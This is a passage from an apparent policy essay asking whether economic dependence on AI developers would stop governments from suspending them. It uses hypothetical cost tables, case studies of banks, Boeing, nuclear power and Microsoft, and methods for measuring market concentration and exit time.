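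Rival developers can give a government the alternative suppliers that Hirschman's small countries lacked. Akimitsu measured competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds the squares of firms' market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The use of frontier models scores about 1,150, equivalent to about nine equal-sized firms. Advanced chip packaging, which current AI chips require, scores 8,100, and one company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. A ministry that can choose among several developers can therefore still depend on the same few factories, whichever developer it chooses. The index also doesn't measure how long a ministry would take to switch developers.

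### When a suspension is worth imposing

Lindblom and Hirschman explain why officials hesitate, but not how much dependence it takes to stop them. A simple test of credibility can help. A suspension is worth imposing if

expected harm avoided > weekly loss × weeks × share that cannot be substituted.

The weekly loss is what users would lose if they had no substitute. The last term reduces it to the loss that remains after users have moved what they can to other suppliers. The following figures are hypothetical. Each suspension lasts eight weeks, and suspending one developer avoids $10 billion of expected harm, for example by removing a 10 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster.

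| Suspension | Weekly loss without substitutes | Share substitutable | Total loss | Harm avoided | Worth imposing? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| One developer, moderate use | $2bn | 50% | $8bn | $10bn | Yes |
| One developer, heavy use | $4bn | 50% | $16bn | $10bn | No |
| One developer, heavy use, better substitutes | $4bn | 80% | $6.4bn | $10bn | Yes |
| Four heavily used developers at once | $16bn | 0% | $128bn | $40bn | No |

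When use of the service doubles, the suspension is no longer worthwhile, even though the developer's conduct and the risk are the same. Better substitutes make the suspension worthwhile again, even though use stays high.

A government might suspend four developers together because their models share a flaw. Customers would then have no rival to move to, and if they also couldn't return to older methods, they could replace none of the lost service. Compared with suspending one developer that has good substitutes, this would avoid four times as much harm at twenty times the cost. The wider suspension would be worthwhile only if people working without AI could replace more than about 69 percent of the service.

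Partial sanctions reduce both the economic loss from a suspension and the harm it avoids. Suppose agents that act on outside computer systems account for 70 percent of the expected harm from the heavily used developer, but only 10 percent of the weekly loss from suspending its whole service. Suspending the agents alone would cost $1.6 billion and avoid $7 billion of harm. Suspending the rest of the service would avoid another $3 billion of harm but cost another $14.4 billion, so officials would have good reason to suspend only the agents.

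A ban on training the next model lets customers keep using current models, but it does nothing about harm from those models. Barnett's proposal to let existing models keep running assumes that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. If one were, governments would have to monitor its use, which is much harder than monitoring training because a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on only a few.

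The substitutable share usually rises as customers adapt. If it were 20 percent in the first two weeks of the heavy-use suspension, 50 percent in the next two and 80 percent after that, the total loss would be $13.6 billion, with $10.4 billion of it in the first four weeks. Four weeks' notice could reduce the total to $6.4 billion if customers made the same adaptations before the service stopped. But the danger would continue during the notice period, so notice would suit a steady risk better than an emergency.

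Officials may also weigh the costs and benefits of a suspension differently from the public. If half of the expected harm would fall after the next election and a minister ignores that half, even the moderate-use suspension would not seem worthwhile to the minister, because its $8 billion cost exceeds the remaining $5 billion of harm. Overestimating the weekly loss also makes a suspension look less worthwhile, which gives developers a reason to exaggerate that loss. The heavy-use suspension costs $6 billion more than the harm it avoids, but it could still be worthwhile if its deterrent effect led other developers to prevent more than $6 billion of harm.

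### Control before knowledge

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a problem now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. When a technology is new, a government can change it cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the economy has adapted to the technology, and change is slow and expensive. Suppose that suspending an AI service for eight weeks would cost $100 million in its first year and $16 billion in its sixth. In the first year, officials have no evidence of harm, so they won't impose even the $100 million cost. In the sixth, they can show that a suspension would avoid $10 billion of harm, but that is less than the suspension would cost.

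Collingridge recommended that governments make decisions they can correct later, which favors keeping alternatives in use. The dilemma is less severe if tests reveal dangerous behavior before a model spreads, or if a small incident exposes a flaw before it causes a large one. It is more severe when the harm comes from wide use itself, as when organizations gradually lose staff who can do a job by hand.

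Barnett also recommends acting early. Among the political obstacles to restraint, Barnett classes societal dependence and geopolitical change as "difficult" to reverse, and company influence, weak deterrence and states' refusal of international verification as "reversible". Barnett does not explicitly say why dependence would be harder to reverse than company influence, but the descriptions suggest a reason. Reversing dependence would require a great many people to change what they do, whereas company influence consists largely of lobbying and using AI to sway public opinion, which a legislature could restrict. If the ratings are right, structural power would be harder to remove than instrumental power.

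The ratings are judgments, though, and the two obstacles are hard to separate. Even if a legislature capped developers' political donations, officials would still hesitate to suspend a service that voters used every day. Lobbying could also defeat a rule that would have stopped dependence from growing.

Barnett is more optimistic about enforcement, reasoning that leaders worried enough to restrain their own country's AI development would probably also punish violations by others. This is plausible while those leaders still strongly fear the harm, but less so if enforcement would require far greater sacrifices from them than the original restraint did.

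### Whether a disaster would overcome structural power

A visible AI disaster might remove much of the protection from regulation that dependence gives the industry. Culpepper's work implies that business loses more often when voters are paying attention, and Pierson accepts that politicians consider long-term consequences when these become salient. Unruh (2002) argues that escape from carbon lock-in may require forces from outside the system. An AI disaster could be such a force, since officials might then fear the consequences of leniency more than those of a suspension.

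A disaster could also lead officials to double their estimate of the harm each suspension would avoid, from $10 billion to $20 billion. Suspending the heavily used developer, which costs $16 billion, would then be worthwhile. But the disaster would not give customers another supplier, so suspending all four developers would still cost $128 billion and avoid only $80 billion of harm.

Research on shocks in other fields gives mixed support to the objection. Johnstone and Schot (2023), in *Shocks, institutional change, and sustainability transitions*, observe that shocks sometimes lead to radical departures, but that sometimes the existing system adapts and survives. *Decarbonization under geoeconomic distress?* examines Germany after it lost its Russian gas supply in 2022. The shock slowed decarbonization in the short term through its effect on operations and helped it in the long term through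 investment, while its political effects were mixed. Almost all Germans must have known about the crisis, yet it did not push climate policy in a single direction.

Public attention may also fade before customers can switch suppliers. If an agency needs a year to replace its model and voters lose interest after three months, officials face the most pressure to suspend the service when a suspension would do the most harm, and little pressure once the agency has a replacement. A government could use those three months to pass a law requiring agencies to prepare a second supplier, which would make a later suspension less harmful.

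Public anger can also lead to penalties that leave the service running, such as large fines, new audits or the removal of executives. In that case, Culpepper would be right that business loses on salient issues, even though dependence had limited which penalties officials were willing to use.

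## How governments treated indispensable industries after past accidents

Large banks, Boeing, nuclear power and Microsoft have each been at the center of a crisis while many people relied on them. If dependence protects companies, officials would have been milder where users had fewer substitutes. But a government can keep a service running without going easy on its owners. For example, it can keep a failed bank open while the bank's shareholders lose everything.

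| Case | Who depended on it | Harshest sanction available | What officials did | How soon | What officials said about dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks, from 2008 | Depositors, borrowers, other banks | Closure, conviction | Invested public money, tightened rules, settled most criminal cases | Money in weeks, new rules from 2010 | Prosecution could hurt the economy |
| Boeing, from 2018 | Airlines, armed forces, NASA | Grounding, conviction, loss of federal contracts | Grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, later dropped the criminal charge | Grounding in days, first settlement in 22 months | Little in the criminal case, but the Air Force had cited the national interest in 2006 |
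| Nuclear power, from 2011 | Electricity users | Closing reactors | Germany closed plants, France upgraded them, Japan left them idle | Days in Germany, ten months in France, 14 months in Japan | Japan's prime minister said society could not survive without reactors |
| Microsoft, from 2023 | Federal agencies, over a billion customers | Loss of federal business | Published severe criticism and recommendations | About ten months | Its importance called for higher standards |

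### Bank rescues and the rules that followed

In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and banks largely stopped lending to each other. Congress authorized $700 billion on October 3 to stabilize the financial system, and within two weeks the US Treasury announced that it would invest $125 billion of it in nine large banks. Britain committed £37 billion to three of its own banks. At this point both governments were trying to keep credit flowing to households and businesses, not to punish anyone.

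When officials kept a troubled bank's services running, how much its shareholders lost depended partly on whether another company could take over. On September 25, 2008, regulators seized Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $307 billion in assets, and sold its banking business to JPMorgan Chase for $1.9 billion. The branches opened the next morning and depositors lost nothing, but the shareholders lost almost everything. Citigroup was several times larger and had no obvious buyer, so the government invested $45 billion in it and guaranteed part of the losses on about $300 billion of its assets. Citigroup's shareholders kept a stake in the company, though a much smaller one.

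Dependence also led to stricter permanent supervision. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the international Basel III standards require large banks to hold more capital, pass stress tests and write "living wills", plans for closing the bank without a public rescue. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that the banks whose failure would do the most damage face the strictest requirements. Being indispensable therefore raised a bank's costs. But none of these rules interrupted banking, and regulators phased many in over several years. The rules may also be less permanent than they look. According to Mehta, American officials tightened the rules for designating systemically important financial institutions in 2023, and a 2026 proposal would partly reverse that.

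### Whether a company can be too big to jail

The later argument over criminal charges against banks is closer to the question of AI incidents, because it concerned misconduct rather than insolvency. In December 2012 HSBC admitted that it had broken US sanctions and failed to stop Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers from laundering at least $881 million. It paid $1.9 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company meets set conditions. Three months later Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some banks had become so large that they were hard to prosecute, because a charge might damage the national or even the world economy.

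Officials rarely give dependence as a reason so openly. Holder soon took the remark back and insisted that no bank was too big to jail. In 2016 the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee published *Too Big to Jail*, which found that senior Justice Department officials had overruled their own money-laundering specialists, who wanted to prosecute HSBC. It also described British government warnings that a prosecution could cause financial instability. The staff had a partisan interest in embarrassing Holder, but they worked from internal Treasury records.

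Prosecutors had the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen particularly in mind. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into Enron, and the firm, which had about 28,000 American employees, fell apart. Its clients moved to the four other large auditors. In 2005 prosecutors had a case against one of those four, KPMG, for selling fraudulent tax shelters, but they deferred prosecution and collected $456 million. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that convicting an organization could hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. A second collapse would have left the largest companies with three auditors to choose from. The two firms were accused of different offenses, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the idea that officials become more careful as substitutes run out.

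The fear of another Andersen may have been exaggerated. Gabriel Markoff, in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none, although prosecutors may have spared the companies most likely to fail. In 2014 Credit Suisse and the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States, and both kept their American licenses. BNP paid $8.97 billion, and New York's banking regulator barred parts of the bank from clearing dollar payments for a year. The regulator announced the ban six months before it began, which gave customers time to make other arrangements, and the rest of the bank kept operating. Regulators could punish a very large bank severely once they had found a penalty that spared its customers.

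### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the model first, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed three days after the second crash. The American grounding lasted 20 months. China did not let the MAX fly again until 2023, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*.

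Airlines had been flying the MAX only since 2017, so most of their passengers still traveled on other aircraft. Grounding it was expensive but did not stop air travel. China could also buy from Airbus, Boeing's only large rival, and China's main airlines have ordered or committed to about 700 Airbus jets since July 2022. But poor trade relations with the United States may explain China's long grounding just as well.

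The criminal case moved much more slowly. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about the flight-control software linked to the crashes. It deferred prosecution the same day in return for a settlement of over $2.5 billion. According to NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*, this included $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total. PubKGroup reported that the department did not require an independent monitor because it attributed the concealment to particular individuals, not the whole company.

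The agreement was due to expire on January 7, 2024. Two days earlier, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, as the families' lawyer recounts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). That May, the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud program, and in July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December, partly because it would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of monitor.

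In May 2025, the department offered Boeing softer terms. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing would pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families, and spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety. It would avoid a conviction and hire its own compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026) reports. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), O'Connor called that argument "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive had already signed a confession. He found that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but that the law gave him no power to refuse it. The last appeal ended in June 2026, according to the case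 history in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

Many observers thought Boeing's defense work would protect it. The company earned 37 percent of its 2023 revenue from US government contracts, Fortune (2024) reported, and a conviction could have put those contracts at risk. Law professors and analysts told The Seattle Times for *Why US government may still do business with Boeing* that the government depended on Boeing too much to exclude it. An expert quoted by Legal Dive expected waivers on national security grounds and approved of them. There were precedents for such an exception:

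- In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle charges that included using a rival's stolen information to win a contract for space launches. The Air Force let it keep competing for contracts and cited a "compelling national interest".
- In 2008 the German engineering company Siemens pleaded guilty to violating US anti-corruption laws. The Pentagon's supply agency ruled that Siemens was still a responsible contractor, as Fortune's *Boeing’s guilty plea to criminal charge* (2024) recalls.

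The government's dependence on Boeing explains only part of how it treated the company. The University of Bath's *Boeing’s fraud case shows that some businesses are still too big* (2024) attributes that treatment to path dependence and switching costs, but the government needed Boeing about as much in July 2024, when prosecutors insisted on a guilty plea, as in May 2025, when they dropped that demand. The administration had changed, a point Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) also makes. The reasons given in the 2025 agreement include Boeing's improved compliance program, continued FAA oversight and the money for the families, but not defense work. And if agencies would have granted waivers anyway, prosecutors did not have to drop the charge to keep military aircraft coming. In March 2025, with the charge still pending, President Trump announced that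 Boeing would build the Air Force's next fighter jet, the F-47.

Dependence on Boeing probably affected the kind of penalty more than its size. Boeing avoided a conviction and an independent monitor, but the Justice Department said its combined criminal penalties of $487.2 million were the legal maximum. The families who objected disputed that this was the maximum.

The FAA was stricter about production. It normally lets Boeing's own staff issue airworthiness certificates, the final confirmation that a new aircraft is safe to fly. It took that authority away for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, returned part of it in September 2025 and returned the rest on July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026). After the panel blowout, it also limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. The limit rose to 42 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production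 Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. In November 2026, Boeing still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from its new production line, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*.

A production limit costs Boeing money every month but lets existing aircraft keep flying. It's a much heavier penalty than the $3.1 million fine the FAA proposed in September 2025, which was less than half an hour of Boeing's revenue. The limit still does some harm to airlines, because Boeing has a backlog of more than 6,200 aircraft and a new customer would have to wait until the 2030s for a MAX. A temporary ban on an AI developer's next model would similarly cost the developer money while leaving its existing models in use.

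### Nuclear power in Germany, France and Japan

An earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Governments elsewhere then had to decide what to do with reactors that had not had an accident, so their decisions were precautions rather than punishments. Nuclear power supplied about 75 percent of France's electricity, more than a quarter of Japan's and 22 percent of Germany's.

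Germany acted first and went furthest after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered the oldest reactors offline, and that summer parliament permanently closed eight of the country's 17 reactors and set a 2022 deadline for closing the rest. France's nuclear regulator concluded in January 2012 that no plant needed to close immediately, but it required operators to add emergency equipment that could survive an extreme disaster. French politicians later struggled even to plan a reduction in nuclear power. A 2015 law aimed to cut its share of electricity to 50 percent by 2025, but parliament moved the date to 2035 and then abolished the target in 2023.

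The country that depended most on nuclear power improved its plants, while Germany, which depended least, closed its own. But Germany also had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and an earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002. Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident. Germany's low dependence may have made the phase-out cheaper without being the reason for it. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by pollution from the coal plants that replaced much of the lost power. When Russian gas stopped flowing in 2022, Germany kept its last three reactors running until April 2023.

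Germany phased out nuclear power but compensated the plants' owners, agreeing in 2021 to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion. Regulators did the opposite with Washington Mutual, keeping the bank's services running while letting its owners take losses.

Japan's response to the 2011 Fukushima accident is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that dependence prevents governments from acting. Japanese reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months. After the accident, new safety tests and reluctant local governments kept stopped reactors from restarting, and by May 2012 all of them were off. Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda warned in June that Japanese society could not survive without nuclear power, and two reactors restarted in July. They stopped again in September 2013, and the country then ran without nuclear power for almost two years.

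Japanese society survived the nuclear shutdown and adapted further than Noda had thought it could. Customers used less electricity, and utilities restarted old power stations and imported more gas and oil. These substitutes were expensive. A 2021 study by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, which caused additional deaths in cold weather.

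The inspection rule also made the shutdown politically easier. The Fukushima disaster had stopped some of Japan's 54 reactors, and in May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked the operator of the Hamaoka plant to shut down its running reactors. The rest stopped for scheduled inspections and stayed off until officials agreed to restart them, so no minister had to order them closed and take the blame for blackouts. A country's dependence on a company probably protects the company less when its permission to operate expires unless officials renew it.

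After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the Japanese government rescued the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which supplied Tokyo's electricity and owed enormous compensation. In July 2012 the government invested ¥1 trillion in TEPCO and took control of it. Existing shareholders kept a reduced stake, which they would probably have lost in a bankruptcy. Courts later acquitted the former executives who stood trial for negligence. In September 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which critics considered too close to the industry, and the new regulator introduced stricter safety rules in 2013.

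### Microsoft after the 2023 email breach

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They forged the tokens that prove a user has logged in, using a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft still did not know how they got the key, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

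The board, a group of government officials and outside experts that reviewed major cyber incidents, concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Google, Amazon and Oracle had protections that Microsoft lacked. The State Department noticed the intrusion only because it paid extra for detailed logs. Microsoft also kept an explanation of the theft online for more than six months, though it knew the explanation was inaccurate.

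The board found that Microsoft had been replacing its signing keys by hand but stopped in 2021, after a large cloud outage followed this work, and never finished an automatic system. The 2016 key therefore remained valid long after Microsoft had meant to retire it. A supplier whose customers can't tolerate interruptions may put off safety work that could cause them.

The board treated Microsoft's importance as a reason to expect more of it. It wrote that products that support national security and the economy require "the highest standards of security, accountability, and transparency." It urged Microsoft to consider delaying new features until security improved, and asked the government's cybersecurity agency to check cloud providers every year and publish the results. It also proposed special reviews of approved cloud services after serious incidents. But the board could only make recommendations,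 and had no power to fine Microsoft or stop agencies from buying its products.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Microsoft's security failures was published on April 2, 2024 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*). On the same day, the cybersecurity agency issued an emergency directive about a separate breach of Microsoft by Russian hackers. The directive ordered federal agencies to search their correspondence with Microsoft for stolen passwords and replace them, so customers had to do much of the immediate work. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members along with those of its other advisory committees.

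The federal government kept buying Microsoft products. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for federal agencies, announced Microsoft discounts that it expected to save $3.1 billion in the first year. Agencies with Microsoft's most expensive license could also use Copilot, its AI assistant, free for up to a year. This resembles the "invest then harvest" pattern of low early prices followed by higher ones, although the government could refuse to pay when the free period ends.

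Agencies plausibly stayed with Microsoft because they depended on it, since moving millions of mailboxes and their connected software would take a long time. But Microsoft was also the victim of a foreign intelligence operation, and no American regulator had a ready-made penalty for poor cloud security. The case is therefore stronger evidence that dependence can survive a serious failure than that it reduces punishment. Banks faced new laws after 2008, while much of what the board wanted from Microsoft remained voluntary.

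### How far these cases apply to AI

Four cases are too few to measure an effect, and all four are famous. Lenient treatment of a giant company attracts more attention than routine punishment of a small one, so the best-known cases may exaggerate how much dependence on a company protects it. Andersen and KPMG come closest to a matched comparison, but their offenses differed, as did the public mood when prosecutors acted.

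Regulators' legal authority over an industry varies as much as society's dependence on it. The FAA could ground the Boeing 737 MAX because an aircraft needs official approval to fly, and bank regulators could seize Washington Mutual because a bank needs a license. Officials may have no comparable power over an AI developer.

AI customers have more suppliers to choose from than airlines do. Suspending one developer might resemble the closure of Washington Mutual if rivals had enough spare computing power to take over its customers. Suspending every developer would be more like idling Japan's reactors, but Japan could restart old power stations, while an office that had dismissed the workers AI replaced might have no substitute.

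AI also changes faster than any of these industries. Boeing's criminal case lasted from January 2021 to June 2026, and an AI developer would replace its models several times in five years. A penalty on one model could arrive after customers had stopped using it, but a limit on new releases, like the FAA's limit on production, would still matter. After 2008, governments had years to strengthen supervision of banks, whose role in the economy was already established. The use of AI could grow a great deal during the same delay.

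## Measuring the economy's dependence on AI developers

If the use of AI grows while officials are deciding on a penalty, the penalty may become harder to impose. Most published figures on AI are a poor guide to how much harder, because they measure the number of firms using it, developers' revenue or investment, rather than what users would lose without it. For example, a firm becomes more dependent on AI when it dismisses the last employee who can do a job without it, even if its spending on AI does not rise.

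Economists and regulators have several methods that come closer to measuring dependence. They developed most of these methods for banks, factories and electricity grids, and few have applied them to AI developers.

### Counting suppliers

Analysts usually start with market concentration, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. If four AI developers have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, equivalent to about 3.3 firms of equal size. If the two largest developers run on the same cloud provider, a failure there would remove 70 percent of the market at once. Counting the two as one supplier raises the index to 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400, equivalent to fewer than two firms of equal size.

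The figure of 3,000 is the better guide if a government suspends the largest developer, because the second-largest can keep operating in the same data centers. If the cloud fails, 5,400 is the better guide. Neither figure measures the remaining suppliers' spare capacity. If the largest developer were suspended, the other three would need 67 percent more capacity to serve everyone. If they had only 10 percent to spare, they could replace 15 percent of the lost service.

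Akimitsu calculated the index for the layers of the AI supply chain as of July 2026. American antitrust agencies treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Layer | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
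| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerator chips | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,396 | at most 1.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (one firm) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 100% (one firm) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu gives only a market share for accelerator chips, so the table shows the square of that share, which is the lowest the index could be.

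Developers are the easiest part of the chain to replace by these numbers, but the figure for model use comes only from OpenRouter, a platform that lets customers reach many developers' models through one connection. Its customers have already set up their software so they can switch. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled about 66 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026. American banks and hospitals are unlikely to use them as heavily.

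Estimates of what companies spend are quite different. Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40 percent of companies' spending on access to models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Those three shares alone give an index of 2,770, well above the antitrust threshold. Menlo has a financial interest in the result and its estimate is about a year old, but whether researchers find the market concentrated clearly depends on whose use they count.

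Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu puts the three largest cloud companies' share at 63 percent, while *Big techs' AI empire*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), puts it at nearly 75 percent in the segment most relevant to AI, the rental of basic computing infrastructure. The paper also notes that these companies charge customers more than the actual cost of moving their data out, a switching cost that the index doesn't capture.

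### Scoring importance

After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, began scoring large banks to decide how much extra capital each must hold. A bank's score is the average of its shares in five categories: size, connections to other financial firms, services that others could not easily replace, complexity and cross-border business.

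A regulator could score AI developers the same way, but an average can hide how hard a developer is to replace, which matters most in a suspension. Suppose Developer A has 40 percent of all AI use and 10 percent of the uses that are hard to replace, while Developer B has 10 percent of all use and 60 percent of the hard-to-replace uses. If A's shares in the other three categories add up to 50 percent and B's to 30 percent, both developers average 20 percent. Yet most of A's customers could move within days, while many of B's could not.

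The Basel method would make this worse. The committee caps the score for hard-to-replace services at 5 percent, because that category had influenced some banks' totals more than the committee intended. With the same cap, A would score 19 percent and B 9 percent. A rule copied from banking would therefore put stricter requirements on A, the developer that is easier to suspend. No regulator appears to publish scores of either kind for AI developers.

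### Removing a sector on paper

Input-output tables record how much each industry buys from every other. Economists can estimate an industry's importance by deleting it from the table and recalculating the output of the rest. Suppose AI developers buy $60 billion of electricity, computing and other inputs a year, and each dollar they spend generates another 67 cents of sales further up the supply chain. Deleting the developers would then reduce the output of other industries by about $100 billion a year.

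That $100 billion is the value of lost orders. The standard calculation assumes that the developers' customers get the same service from somewhere else, usually abroad, so it leaves out losses such as those of an insurer that can no longer process claims. The opposite assumption is that every customer needs AI in fixed proportion to its output, which implies that whole industries shut down when the service stops. The real loss would fall between the two, and official tables do little to narrow the range because they don't treat AI models as a separate industry.

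Customers' spending on AI is also a poor guide to what they would lose without it. Akimitsu uses a standard result in economics, that a rise in an input's price raises the cost of the final product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If AI accounts for 0.1 percent of a hospital's costs, doubling its price raises those costs by 0.1 percent. But if the hospital can't discharge patients without the software, losing the service could cost it far more than its annual AI bill. Akimitsu makes the same argument about gallium, a metal that adds almost nothing to the cost of a chip but that some chips can't be made without.

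Akimitsu cites supporting evidence from a 2016 study of natural disasters by Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat, who found that when a disaster struck a supplier, its customers suffered large losses, mainly when they bought specialized inputs that were hard to replace. The difficulty in applying this to AI is finding out which uses are specialized.

### Tracing hidden suppliers

A hospital may buy software for writing discharge letters from a small vendor without knowing that the software sends every letter to one developer's model, which runs in one company's data centers. Supplier mapping traces these connections. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and insurers to keep registers of their technology contracts, partly so that regulators can find providers that many of these firms use.

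Public contracts show that the largest developers share some cloud providers. According to Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026), OpenAI has committed to buying $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and Anthropic $30 billion. If both ran entirely on Microsoft's cloud, the index calculated from Menlo's spending shares would be about 4,930 instead of 2,770. This is a worst case, because both developers also use other clouds. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon.

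Maps of this kind seldom show how strong each connection is. A vendor that can change models by editing one setting looks the same as a vendor that would need a year to do so.

### Watching what happens when a service stops

An outage shows directly what users do without a service. In an early case in 2023, Italy's data protection authority moved against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service in the country for about four weeks. In their first study of the block, which covered over 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools for getting around internet blocks.

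The following year Kreitmeir and Raschky published different results for more than 36,000 users. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The two studies differ on who was affected and how, but neither found lasting damage. That is weak evidence about the present, because in 2023 programmers mostly asked ChatGPT for help with code they were writing themselves, whereas many firms now have agents write it.

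A more recent test began on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued an export control order that led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* explains that this affected American customers too because the order covered any foreign person anywhere, and Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones. International access to the more widely used model returned on July 1. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the shutdown interrupted businesses that had built the models into their everyday systems in the middle of tasks, and that their contracts usually gave them no right to compensation.

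Researchers could compare those businesses with similar ones that used other models. The result would still understate dependence on Anthropic as a whole, because its older models and its rivals' models remained available. Losses from the nineteen-day outage also can't simply be scaled to estimate losses from outages of other lengths. Staff can postpone a day's work with little disruption but not a month's, and over several months they can arrange substitutes that they couldn't arrange in three weeks.

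### Rehearsing an exit

The most direct way to measure exit time is an exit exercise, in which an organization cuts a working process off from its usual model, moves it to another, and records how long speed and accuracy take to return to normal. The recorded time has to include legal review, security approval and retraining as well as the technical work. European financial firms must have exit plans for important technology suppliers, but a written plan can only provide an estimate of exit time.

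A successful exercise can still give too optimistic a result, because only one customer leaves at a time. Suppose a bank needs four weeks to move to a rival developer, and the rival has enough engineers to help two banks at a time. If ten banks have to move at once, the last two finish after 20 weeks and the average is 12, although each bank's own exercise would have recorded four. Customers also tend to get advance notice of an exercise, which a government might not give after a serious incident.

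Organizations have good reasons to avoid exit exercises, which are expensive and disrupt normal work. A bad result may also oblige managers to spend more on a backup. The Pentagon's removal of Claude showed how long an exit took without a planned exercise, but only for a military customer with unusual security requirements.

### Adoption, revenue and the use of several models

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely with the question asked. In 2025, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 88 percent of the organizations it surveyed used AI in at least one part of their business. The US Census Bureau found in mid-2025 that only about 9 percent of American businesses had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. McKinsey's sample contained many large companies, while most businesses in the Census survey are small. AI use has grown since then. Both surveys count a shop that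 wrote one advertisement with a chatbot the same as an insurer that handles all its claims with AI agents.

Revenue is a little more informative, because customers presumably value a service at no less than they pay for it. Világgazdaság reports that OpenAI had revenue of $2 billion a month at the end of March 2026, or $24 billion a year. That was less than 0.1 percent of American GDP, even if all of it came from the United States. OpenAI has grown since then, though how fast is disputed. Liu and Mishra, in *Who's paying whom?*, cite a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion lower than the company had suggested.

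Developers' revenue can understate or overstate how much the economy depends on them. It understates dependence if customers would lose much more than they pay when cut off, like a hospital that can't discharge patients without the service. It overstates dependence if customers could switch to a nearly equivalent rival within a day. A price war could also reduce revenue while customers were building more of their work around the models.

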